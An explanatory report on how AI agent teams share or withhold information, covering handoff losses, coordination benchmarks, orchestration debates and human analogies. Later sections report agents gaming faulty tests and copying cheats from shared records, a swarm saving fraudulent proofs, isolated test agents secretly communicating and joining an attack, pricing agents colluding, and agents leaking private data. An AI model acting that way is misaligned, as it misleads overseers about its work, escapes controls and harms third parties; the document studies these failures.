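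Users may have little control over what a subagent leaves out. *Context Cartography* (2026) examines a design in which subagents automatically filter and condense what they return, and users cannot set how much is kept. The design also has no explicit mechanism for merging several subagents' reports, so the orchestrator may receive two clues that make sense only together and not connect them.

Attaching evidence to a report can help. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents report their progress, any change they want, and the tool output that supports what they say. Removing any one of these from the reports lowered the team's success, and removing the evidence lowered it most, though the researchers ran each version only twice. If the database subagent had attached the log lines it relied on, the orchestrator might have noticed the lock.

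Longer chains of handoffs lose more information. If each agent summarizes the previous agent's summary and keeps 90 percent of what matters, five handoffs keep 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested such chains with six models from two providers, and every model lost information. Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries, and that part disappeared when each agent wrote its summary from the original record. In the calculation above, the fifth summary would then keep 90 percent. But an agent that doesn't know why the lock matters might still leave it out.

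Summaries can also change the meaning of what they keep. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how restrictions weaken during handoffs, for example when a summary turns an order to stop into a caveat. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a similar problem in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents work on shared goals such as raising money for charity. The agents regularly condense their memories, keeping conclusions like "I checked the document thoroughly" but dropping the doubts that went with them.

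Later agents then build on the mistake. In an *OrchestraBench* (2026) experiment with Claude, the average spread of hidden errors rose from 0.93 to 4.67 as the chain grew from three steps to seven. Tool failures did not spread at all, probably because a failed tool usually returns an error message, while an omitted fact gives no warning.

A developer could let agents bypass the orchestrator and message each other, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the team. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. An orchestrator with 99 subagents needs only 99 connections, but all their reports must fit in its context. At 2,000 tokens each, the reports would take up 198,000 tokens, almost all of the 200,000-token window that Anthropic described for its research system. A larger team therefore needs shorter summaries, which leave out more.

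### A hundred agents with one piece each

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams without an orchestrator. It split the data for 30 computing tasks equally among copies of one model, which had no assigned roles and could decide what to share and with whom. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect everyone's result. The medium-difficulty tasks include running totals, where each agent mainly needs its neighbour's result. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other.

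The researchers tested 54 combinations of three models, six team sizes and three ways of communicating, for a total of 1,620 runs. The average success rate was 36.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B. With 50 or more agents, success on the hardest tasks fell to zero. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.1. The last column is calculated from the one before it, which counts each pair of agents once in each direction.

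| Agents | Success on easiest tasks | Success on middle tasks | Success on hardest tasks | Messages per pair | Messages per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 36% | 2.80 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 72% | 55% | 17% | 1.94 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 10% | 1.19 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 6% | 0.72 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 38% | 17% | 0% | 0.25 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 41% | 14% | 0% | 0.14 | 13.9 |

Communication became much thinner as teams grew. An agent in a team of 100 sent about as many messages as one in a team of 20, but it had five times as many teammates to reach. The number of messages an agent sends may be limited by how much it can do before the rounds run out.

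The decline in success was partly due to the total amount of data, which grew with the team, and not only to communication. Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. With enough data for two agents, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent solved 80 percent of the hardest tasks and a pair solved 41 percent. With enough data for 50 agents, the single agent solved 27 percent and the team solved none. Dividing the data greatly reduced success, but the larger problems were also harder for a single agent with all the data.

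Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather information well but fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is a score that gives partial credit for answers that come close. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial score of 88 percent but a success rate of 62 percent. However, an agent may also come close without having all the facts, for example if it has heard from only 95 of its 100 teammates.

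Their log analysis more directly separates gathering information from combining it. They classified about 300 runs, of which 153 succeeded. A single run could fail in more than one way.

| What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough teammates | 112 |
| Agents submitted different answers | 90 |
| Agents received all the data but calculated wrongly | 86 |

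In one run, an agent submitted an answer of 208 after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. The correct answer was 114. Only the last row clearly fits the idea that agents have the facts but can't combine them. The most common problem came earlier, when agents didn't recognize that they were still missing information.

These results are consistent with HiddenBench, where GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 93 percent of the time once software had disclosed every fact. Those agents needed only a handful of short facts to make one choice, whereas sorting requires an exact answer built from many parts. If each part independently has a 99 percent chance of arriving, all the parts arrive 96 percent of the time when there are four, but only 37 percent of the time when there are 100. Even full disclosure might not be enough for the largest sorting tasks, since a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with enough data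 for 100 agents solved only 10 percent of the hardest tasks.

All three models are open models from 2025, so newer or commercial ones may do better.

### Two halves of a map

The agents in Silo-Bench mostly exchange numbers, which mean the same thing to all of them. In other tasks, agents first have to agree on how to describe what they see. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested this with six-by-six mazes. Two agents each got a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. Their score was the share of the shortest route they covered, so a pair that stopped two steps from the end of an eight-step route scored 0.75.

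The researchers tested 32 models on mazes in three ways. About half of them solved nearly every maze alone when they had the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they still worked alone but had to combine two half-maps. Nearly all did worse again when each half went to a separate copy of the model. The information was the same in the last two tests, so the further drop in performance came from having to collaborate.

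In one conversation, a grok-3 agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, while its partner used column and row. Neither noticed the mismatch because the maze started at (1,1) and ended at (5,5), which are the same in both systems. The partner then reported a wall at (1,2), where the first agent's map showed a path, and the first agent accepted a wall that wasn't there. Both were willing to share information but failed to communicate it correctly, much like departments that use different words for the same fault.

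A good first message prevents many such mistakes. OpenAI's o3 opened by explaining its coordinates, listing what it could see and asking for the squares it was missing. Pairs of o3 agents scored 0.88, while pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents, which began more vaguely, scored 0.39. Mixed pairs scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's style.

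Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the opening message before a second GPT-4.1-mini replaced it. This substantially improved the result, even though o3 had only half the map and so could not have revealed the solution. Bringing in o3 later helped less. Developers might therefore gain more from using a strong model to start the conversation than from adding one once the team is struggling.

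In the office game, o3 bargained over free information, but in the maze it shared everything it could see without being asked, so its withholding probably wasn't a fixed trait.

### Code that works until someone merges it

In a more realistic test, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same open-source program. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and the two could communicate only through messages. The features were compatible, but their reference solutions conflicted in 77 percent of the 652 tasks, so the agents had to coordinate. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

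Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Their messages significantly reduced conflicts between edits for most models but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents avoided conflicts by telling each other which lines they would change, but they often did not say what the code should do. In one case, two agents carefully divided up the lines and still failed because they had never discussed which values to use.

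Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42 percent, an agent had clearly explained its plan, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The other 26 percent were mainly failures to communicate, so more messages alone would probably not have prevented most of the 50. The researchers suggest that training makes models distrust claims they can't check, but an agent in this test had to rely on its partner's account of code it couldn't see.

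On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some of this drop is expected if each new agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, the success rate would be 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four. If instead each pair of agents had its own 31 percent chance of a conflict that made the task fail, the rates would be 32 and 10 percent. The actual results lie between these two patterns, so the extra features alone don't seem to explain the decline.

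Code can also fail when agents avoid editing the same lines. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) measures failures in which separate changes merge without visible conflict but the combined program behaves wrongly. This can happen when one agent relies on code that another agent has since changed.

Working separately may help an agent finish its own part of a task but hide information it needs to make that part fit with the rest. *WideSWE* (2026) contains 120 tasks that require coordinated changes in several code repositories, and the best of seven configurations solved 42.5 percent. Working on the repositories independently sometimes recovered changes that agents would otherwise have missed, but it did not improve overall success. Working on them jointly could give agents useful information from related repositories.

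### What does it cost to move context?

Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of arranging an exchange, such as finding a partner, bargaining and checking that the other side delivers. Canhui Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, adapts this idea to agents. When an agent passes on information, the main cost is making its context usable for whoever receives it. Liu calls this "contextual transaction cost" and adds it up over all the events in a run:

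*CTC* = Σ (*w*₁*τ* + *w*₂*H* + *w*₃*C* + *w*₄*D* + *w*₅*V* + *w*₆*G*)

- *τ* is the cost in tokens and time.
- *H* counts a handoff between agents.
- *C* is information lost through compression.
- *D* is drift in meaning.
- *V* is the work of checking.
- *G* is the cost of governance, such as managing permissions.

The weights *w* set how much each term matters. For example, the database subagent's five-line report keeps *τ* low but makes *C* high because it omits the lock. Sending the whole log makes *τ* high and *C* low, and adding another agent to check the report raises *V*. According to Liu, dividing up work is worthwhile only if the gains from specialization, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed the added context, computing and governance overhead.

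In Liu's simulation of 8,000 invented tasks, teams that resembled a production line, a managed hierarchy or a committee did worse than a single agent. Teams did better with a blackboard (a shared memory where agents read and write the state of the work) and best with a system that adapted its structure to the task. But Liu decided how each feature of a task would affect the benefits and drawbacks, so the simulation mainly shows what the theory implies.

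Real agents produced different results. The table shows results from 12 runs of each arrangement with small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Efficiency combines quality, success and cost.

| Arrangement | Quality | Context cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 92.0 | 0.9 | 81.4 |
| Production line | 89.0 | 8.6 | 39.9 |
| Blackboard | 94.1 | 9.8 | 45.1 |
| Adaptive | 92.6 | 7.0 | 53.6 |

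The blackboard had the highest quality, but its two-point lead could easily be chance in so few runs. The single agent succeeded every time, so a team had little room to do better. With weaker open models, all three team arrangements improved quality, though the single agent was still the most efficient. Liu concludes that a single agent is often best for small tasks that a strong model can handle, while tasks that need much evidence or independent checking can justify a team.

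### One context or several?

Developers disagreed openly about this trade-off in June 2025. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025), who works at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argued for one continuous context. In his example, a team has to copy the game Flappy Bird. One subagent misunderstands its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros, while another builds a bird that doesn't move as it should. Giving both subagents the full task might prevent the misunderstanding, but they could still choose clashing styles because neither sees the other's work. Yan therefore recommends sharing full records between agents and, by default, using a single agent that works step by step.

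Anthropic published its case for separate contexts the next day. On its own research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split up the search and found them, while the single agent searched too slowly and failed. Subagents can search in parallel without filling the orchestrator's context with every page they read.

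The two companies disagreed less than they appeared to in their posts, because they had different kinds of work in mind. Anthropic warned that teams were a poor fit for tasks that require a shared context, including most coding. Yan accepted subagents that only answer well-defined questions. Two agents can usually read the same page without trouble, but if both write code, their choices have to fit together.

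The two companies' views have since moved closer together. In January 2026, Anthropic advised developers to start with a single agent, since teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. It also recommended dividing work by the context it requires. For example, an agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why it made each choice. In one experiment, agents with separate roles as planner, programmer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

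By April 2026, Cognition was using teams in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a team in which one agent reviews code that another has written. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, and about 58 percent of them are severe. Cognition found that this works best when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's context, because it has less to read and is more likely to question the original instructions. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the context, so the size of this benefit is unclear.

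Anthropic explained its team's success mainly by the extra tokens it used. On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) casts doubt on that as a general explanation. In its experiment, a single GPT-5.5 agent was forced to make as many model calls as an orchestrated agent had made on the same task. This made the single agent behave only slightly more like the orchestrated one. On one benchmark, 5 percent of the forced runs used the web, compared with 98 percent of the orchestrated runs. So orchestration also seems to change what agents do with their extra calls.

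Keeping all the work in a single context has its own problems. Models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows, and an agent that runs out of room has to summarize its own history. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that such summaries made agents worse at recognizing when they had finished. In effect, the agent hands the work over to itself and loses information in the process.

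*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) sets these two costs against each other. Let *G* be a measure of how likely the next stretch of work is to fail, and let *A* be the extra failure that comes from the length of the full record. The cost of the handoff is

*h* = *G*(summary) − *G*(full record) + *A*

If agents do equally well with the summary and the full record, *h* equals *A*. The summary has then lost something useful, but its shorter length makes up for it. A developer who compares only the final results could conclude that the summary lost nothing.

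### Shared files, message boards and directories

Changing how agents communicate does not fix the problem on its own. Silo-Bench compared direct messages, broadcasts to the whole team and a shared set of files. The table shows each model's average success rate.

| Model | Direct messages | Broadcasts | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
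| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that shared files usually do worse, but files came last only for DeepSeek-V3.1, and broadcasts came last for the other two models. Direct messages were the safest choice because they came first or close to first for all three.

Files have the advantage of preserving the original record. Anthropic recommends that subagents save long results to a file and send the orchestrator a reference to it. If the database subagent did this, a later agent could check the original log lines instead of relying on a summary. Anthropic doesn't quantify the benefit, though, and a file only helps if an agent opens it. Agents in the AI Village wrote guides for newcomers without telling them the guides existed, and recorded lessons they later had to relearn.

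Shared files seem to help more when agents also use them to coordinate. In *AgentRoom* (2026), coding agents worked at the same time in a workspace that combined their edits automatically. Most of the improvement came from letting agents claim files, announce their progress and look up what others were doing, rather than from the workspace alone. Without coordination, a team did worse than one agent with the same amount of computing. These results rely mostly on a language model's rating of the code, which is weaker evidence than independent tests.

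*Before the Pull Request* (2026) similarly found that claiming files did not by itself stop agents from repeating a teammate's discoveries, but combining claims with a shared record did. Here, claims let teammates see which work is already taken, although they can look territorial, like some agents' habit of keeping to their own files.

The best evidence for directories still comes from experiments by Park and colleagues and by Pappu and colleagues, in which listing what an agent knew or naming the experts recovered much of the lost performance on some tasks. These gains look larger than any from changing the communication channel in Silo-Bench, but the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison.

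No study seems to have directly measured what a bridging agent contributes. The closest evidence comes from Silo-Bench, where some agents became collectors without being assigned that role. Having a collector suited simple tasks such as finding the largest number, but it reduced success on the hardest tasks because the collector received more data than it could handle. The secretary that summarized HiddenBench discussions also had mixed results.

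### Do boundaries, growth and bridges work as predicted?

If agents resemble people in organizations, they should mostly message members of their assigned group, even when they need facts from elsewhere. Silo-Bench had no groups, and its agents' messages largely matched the structure of each task. When the agents had to find the largest number, almost all of them wrote to one agent, and when they calculated running totals, they wrote mostly to their neighbours. The instructions hinted at each task's structure, but the agents were at least able to contact the teammates they needed to reach.

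Agents can still end up in silos because of how people set them up. Reid and colleagues point out that business units tend to automate their work independently, even though an agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with others that set up computer access and payroll. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies a scenario in which each programmer has an agent, and these agents may not know about each other. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) divides both the evidence and the authority to act among agents with different owners.

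Agents may not share information even when they have a way to do so. Cognition found that subagents did not by default report discoveries to their manager for the rest of the team to use. Managers also assumed that subagents knew things only the managers had read. Yan attributes the missing messages to training, since the models had never worked in settings that required such messages. Specialists in a firm may instead fail to share because they have their own goals and habits. Researchers still need to test whether a group boundary has an effect of its own.

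The prediction about growth has more support. In Silo-Bench, larger teams succeeded less often and had less contact between each pair of agents. In CooperBench, success fell with each added agent. But neither experiment measured how much useful information passed between groups, and Silo-Bench gave larger teams more data to process.

No evidence yet confirms that bridging agents help. If one agent connected two groups of 50 and forwarded everything, it could overwhelm the receiving group, much as the data overwhelmed the collectors in Silo-Bench. If it summarized the information instead, it would add another handoff.

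## When is it better for agents not to share?

Agents working separately on the same question should keep their answers to themselves at first, because an agent that sees a teammate's answer tends to copy it, including any mistakes. Experiments on people suggest that the agents should share their answers later, since groups that alternate between working apart and sharing get most of the benefits of both. Agents should also keep confidential information from anyone who isn't entitled to it. In practice, agents often share too much. Cheating has spread through shared records, and agents that were supposed to be isolated have found a way to talk to each other.

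### What need-to-know rules cost

Intelligence agencies often restrict secrets to people who can show they need them for their work. This deliberately creates silos to limit the damage that one spy or careless employee can do. The 9/11 Commission (2004) pointed out that such a rule works only if someone can tell in advance who will need the information. In January 2000, the National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify one of the future hijackers, but nobody asked for it. In other cases, the rules didn't allow an answer to people who requested information. Employees risked punishment for revealing a secret but not for failing to share one.

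The 9/11 Commission proposed that reports begin with a version without the sources, which as many people as possible may read. Readers could then ask for more detail, and the system would record who asked. But sharing can also go too far. The Commission found that after the attacks, officials passed on practically every reported threat, "however dubious", even to the President.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, made a regular exception to its secrecy. According to interviews in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where staff from otherwise separate divisions could discuss everything. Military leaders objected at first. The colloquium let a physicist hear about a problem in another division without first proving that he needed to know.

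### Why breaks help people search

Besides protecting secrets, limiting contact can help a group find better solutions. In a 2007 computer simulation by Lazer and Friedman, problem solvers either copied a more successful neighbour or tried a small change to their own solution. Closely connected solvers did better at first, but loosely connected ones found better solutions in the long run, because a decent early solution didn't spread to everyone before someone found a better one.

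Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested a similar idea on people. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds and earned money for every round in which they found the best route. Some could see the other two members' latest routes in every round, some in every third round, and some never.

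| Contact with the others | Trials in which the group found the best route | Different routes tried per trial | Average quality of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | Good |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | Good |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | Worse |

Constant contact helped weak players by letting them copy better routes, but it left the group with fewer routes to learn from. Groups with occasional contact and groups with none differed in how often they found the best route, but that difference could be due to chance. The case for occasional contact is that it raised the average result without making groups less likely to find the best route.

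Even the person with the best route in a group gained from seeing worse ones. After two rounds of working apart, the others had often found good stretches of road that the leader had missed. When leaders could see their neighbours' routes, their own routes became more like them.

The advantage disappeared in a second set of trials, where participants could reload their own best route with one click. Groups found the best route in 38 to 39 percent of trials however much contact they had, because people kept returning to their earlier routes and explored less. An AI agent usually has its earlier attempts in its context, so it may be more like these participants than the ones in the table, and may not benefit from breaks in contact either. Giving an agent a fresh context between rounds might restore some of the exploration, though Bernstein and colleagues tested only people. They also expect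 no benefit from breaks when a task doesn't reward exploration or when a piece of one solution is useless in another.

People may also need privacy to try something new. Workers at a Chinese electronics factory knew faster ways to do their jobs and taught them to newcomers, but they switched to the official procedure whenever a manager came into view. They said explaining a better method took effort and could get them into trouble. A researcher had two production lines curtained off for five months. Output on those lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free devices per hour, while output on the other lines stayed at about 218.

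The exact size of the gain is uncertain because only two lines had curtains. The curtains hid workers from managers, but workers on the same line could still see and help each other, and managers still knew how many devices each line produced. A closer equivalent for agents would be a place to draft and experiment before presenting a result to the orchestrator. Developers could still read what the agents do there.

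### Are copies of one model ever independent?

Suppose three agents check whether a change to the payment system is safe, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If the second and third agents copy the first, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, which is no better than running one agent.

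Keeping agents apart stops them from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent if they all run on the same model. Anthropic started 30 such agents on a programming project at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. When a swarm had to "create something impressive", over half of the agents built a compiler or a program that renders images by tracing rays of light. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

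If the three reviewers behave as a single agent half the time and independently the rest, their majority is right about 85 percent of the time, roughly midway between the two results above. Different models or different evidence would make them more independent. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends always monitoring agents with a different model from their own, ideally one from another family, because something in a shared environment that misleads one copy could mislead them all.

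### Forty-five agents look for security flaws

Anthropic compared agents that could communicate with agents that could not in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one arrangement, a swarm of 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to search. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned section of the code. A separate agent decided which of the swarm's findings were new and valid.

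With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the swarm used about four times as many tokens. The independent agents had also been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it.

| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
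| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | About 4.9 | About 3.2 |

Correcting for tokens shrinks the swarm's lead in flaws found from nearly 13 to 1 to about 3 to 1, and counting only the core code shrinks it further to about 1.5 to 1. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on that last measure, which slightly understates the swarm's performance because its 27 million tokens include those it spent outside the core code. Anderson's summary that the methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same number of tokens holds only for the core code.

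So the forum may have contributed little. The swarm's agents could also look where flaws were easiest to find, and they built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of search. To find out what communication adds, researchers would have to give independent agents the same freedom to choose where to look.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the independent agents found nine that the much larger swarm had missed. The swarm may still be the more efficient way to use extra tokens. At its average rate, it would have found about 64 more flaws with another 6.5 million tokens, if that rate had held.

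A developer can also use the separate search to estimate how much the swarm missed. The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, or 57 percent. If those 21 are typical of the flaws in the core code, the swarm missed about four in ten. It probably missed more, because both searches are likely to find the easy flaws first. This estimate requires that the two searches don't exchange findings, which is a good reason to keep a few agents apart even when the others work better together.

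### Cheating that spreads between agents

Shared records can also pass on bad methods. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code always failed it, and told them not to write code just to satisfy that test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. Making the test pass anyway was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

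Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and varied what each agent saw of its teammates' work. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. The table shows results from three experiments on teams.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
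| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats in the last experiment, yet a third of the agents that saw them cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test, which a correct solution can't do. An "accepted" label also suggests that cheating is allowed, and some agents cited it as their reason for cheating. Developers who leave rejected work in a shared record should expect some agents to copy it. Vaid didn't test whether deleting the cheat would stop the copying.

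The agents needed a better test more than they needed isolation, which would not have prevented all of the cheating. When agents working alone were told, in one extra sentence, that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

Handoffs usually cause trouble by losing information, but here starting with a fresh context reduced cheating. After an agent had seen an accepted cheat, either that agent or a new one with only its notes faced a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that continued in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 39 percent of the new agents and 32 percent of agents that had not seen a cheat earlier.

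In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11 percent in the first round to 30 percent three rounds later. But none of the 3,055 agents in networks that worked on a second problem cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

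More communication can reduce cheating if it includes a warning. When agents could see one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 cheated. A warning from one honest teammate in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings lost most of their effect once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. In another experiment, 82 percent of warned agents cheated in that case, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

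Something similar happened without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm that was proving mathematical theorems and automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library. One agent found a loophole in the checker. Agents that browsed the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs instead, and the swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. According to Vaid, some agents reported the cheat to the others but had no way to stop it.

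### Agents that were meant to work alone

Developers can't assume that agents are isolated just because nobody gave them a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to take a security test alone, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

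These agents shared findings and divided up work, and some risked failing their own tests to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they had a common interest in finding ways to cheat. The sharing was itself harmful for the people running the test, because once agents pool their answers, the test no longer measures what each can do alone.

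According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents. If so, training that improves teamwork could also make agents less able to stay independent of each other.

Markets depend on a similar separation, since competing sellers are not supposed to agree on prices. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game in which each had to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still coordinated by reading a public list of offers and matching each other's prices to the penny.

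### Confidential information

An agent may hold information that one teammate needs and another must not see, so refusing to share is sometimes part of its job. Agents often share information they should withhold. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, for example, some buyers' agents revealed their private spending policies to sellers.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar lapse from a study in which researchers tried to provoke failures in agents that had email accounts and other tools. One agent refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the entire email, the agent forwarded it without removing the number.

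Secrets can also leak inside a team without appearing in its final answer. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a set of privacy tests for agent teams, private information got into the final output in about 27 percent of cases but into messages between agents in about 69 percent. A developer who checks only what the user sees would miss many of these leaks. The tests used older models, including GPT-4o, so current rates may be lower. How much a leak matters depends on who can read the messages. A leak between two agents in the same hospital department may be harmless, but one between a patient's agent and an insurer's may not be.

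The safest way to protect a secret is to keep it out of an agent's context, since the agent can't reveal what it never receives. The drawback, which the 9/11 Commission described, is that someone has to decide in advance what the agent will need. The Commission's proposal for reports would suit agents too. A database agent could tell the whole team that it has a record of every job that ran on Monday night, but give the details only to teammates with permission. The others would then know whom to ask. Software outside the agents should check the permission, because a cleverly worded request might persuade an agent to ignore its instructions.

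### What to share, with whom and when

These results suggest a practical rule. An agent should promptly send a fact, with a reference to its source, to any teammate who is allowed to see it and whose work it could change. If other agents are supposed to answer the same question independently, it should withhold its conclusions from them until they have answered. Solutions should go into a shared record only after they pass a test that the agents couldn't see, but warnings should go to everyone immediately.

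The rule treats facts and conclusions differently because a teammate that never hears a unique fact can't take it into account, as in a hidden profile, while one that hears a conclusion too early may stop looking. The distinction is imperfect, since a sufficiently telling fact also reveals the conclusion. Nobody appears to have tested the rule as a whole, so it is worth trying on a case.

Suppose a lead agent is investigating why payments stall on Monday nights. One agent reads the database logs, another reads the network logs, and a reviewer will later read both. The database agent finds that the backup job locked a table for eleven minutes, in a log that also contains customers' names. Under the rule, it immediately tells the lead agent and the network agent which table the job locked, when and for how long. It leaves out the names and says where the original log lines are. The database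 and network agents have different evidence, so waiting would do little to protect their independence.

The database agent also suspects that the lock causes the stalls. It tells the lead agent but not the reviewer, which makes its own diagnosis from the logs. If the reviewer also blames the lock, its agreement is stronger evidence than if it had started from the database agent's opinion. If it blames something else, the lead agent knows that the question is still open.

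Now suppose the network agent stops the alarm by setting the monitoring software to report only stalls longer than fifteen minutes. The automatic check passes, but customers still can't pay. If the team's record marks this as an accepted fix, agents working on other faults may copy it. The rule keeps it out of the record because it requires a test payment to go through during the backup, and that payment would fail. An agent that notices the trick before the test should warn the whole team immediately.

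The rule can fail at the first step, because a database agent that knows nothing about the stalls has no reason to think that a routine lock could change anyone's work. The lead agent therefore has to tell it what the team is trying to explain. Waiting for a separate diagnosis also takes time, and the shop loses sales while payments are down. Moving the backup to a quieter hour is easy to undo, so the lead agent could ask permission to do that straight away and let the reviewer finish afterwards.

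## Which causes of human withholding exist in a language model?

People withhold knowledge to protect their careers, avoid exploitation or repay slights. A language model has few of these reasons unless its developers build in something with the same effect. The main cause it shares with people is limited attention, because an agent can also fail to notice what a teammate needs. An agent may also withhold because it is imitating human text, because training rewarded the habit, or because it lacks information that would have prompted it to share. The evidence is better for training and missing information than for imitation, but nobody seems to have tested all three together.

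### Six human causes

| Why a person withholds | What could do the same work in an agent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Career and status | A score for its own contribution, or a record that other agents read | A salary, a promotion or a job to lose |
| Fear of exploitation | A calculation that sharing costs more than it returns | Anything of its own to lose |
| Remembered slights | Notes about past refusals | Any memory outside its context and files |
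| Felt ownership | A record that it wrote the file | Attachment, as far as anyone has shown |
| Effort | Limits on tokens or time | Tiredness |
| Limited attention | A long context, or no information about what teammates need | Very little |

Maria is hard to replace because only she understands the backup job. An agent can't protect itself this way, because its operator can copy it together with everything in its context. Anthropic writes that agents have "no reputation to lose" and can be "forked or repurposed at will", meaning copied or given another job. This removes one reason to hoard, but also one reason to help, since an agent that refuses a request doesn't lose anyone's goodwill.

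The effort of sharing explains less withholding in agents than in people. Agents in the office game by Yadav and colleagues gave nothing up by sending information, so those that failed to send it weren't saving themselves work. Outside such games, sharing does take work. Anthropic notes that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it, so an agent with a tight token budget may have to choose between the two.

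As for ownership, tests of whether models favour what is "theirs" have had mixed results.

People and agents are most alike when they withhold information because they don't realize someone needs it. According to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how within organizations, most know-how stays unshared because employees don't know who could use it and nothing prompts them to offer it. A subagent that finds the lock without knowing that payments have stalled is in the same position.

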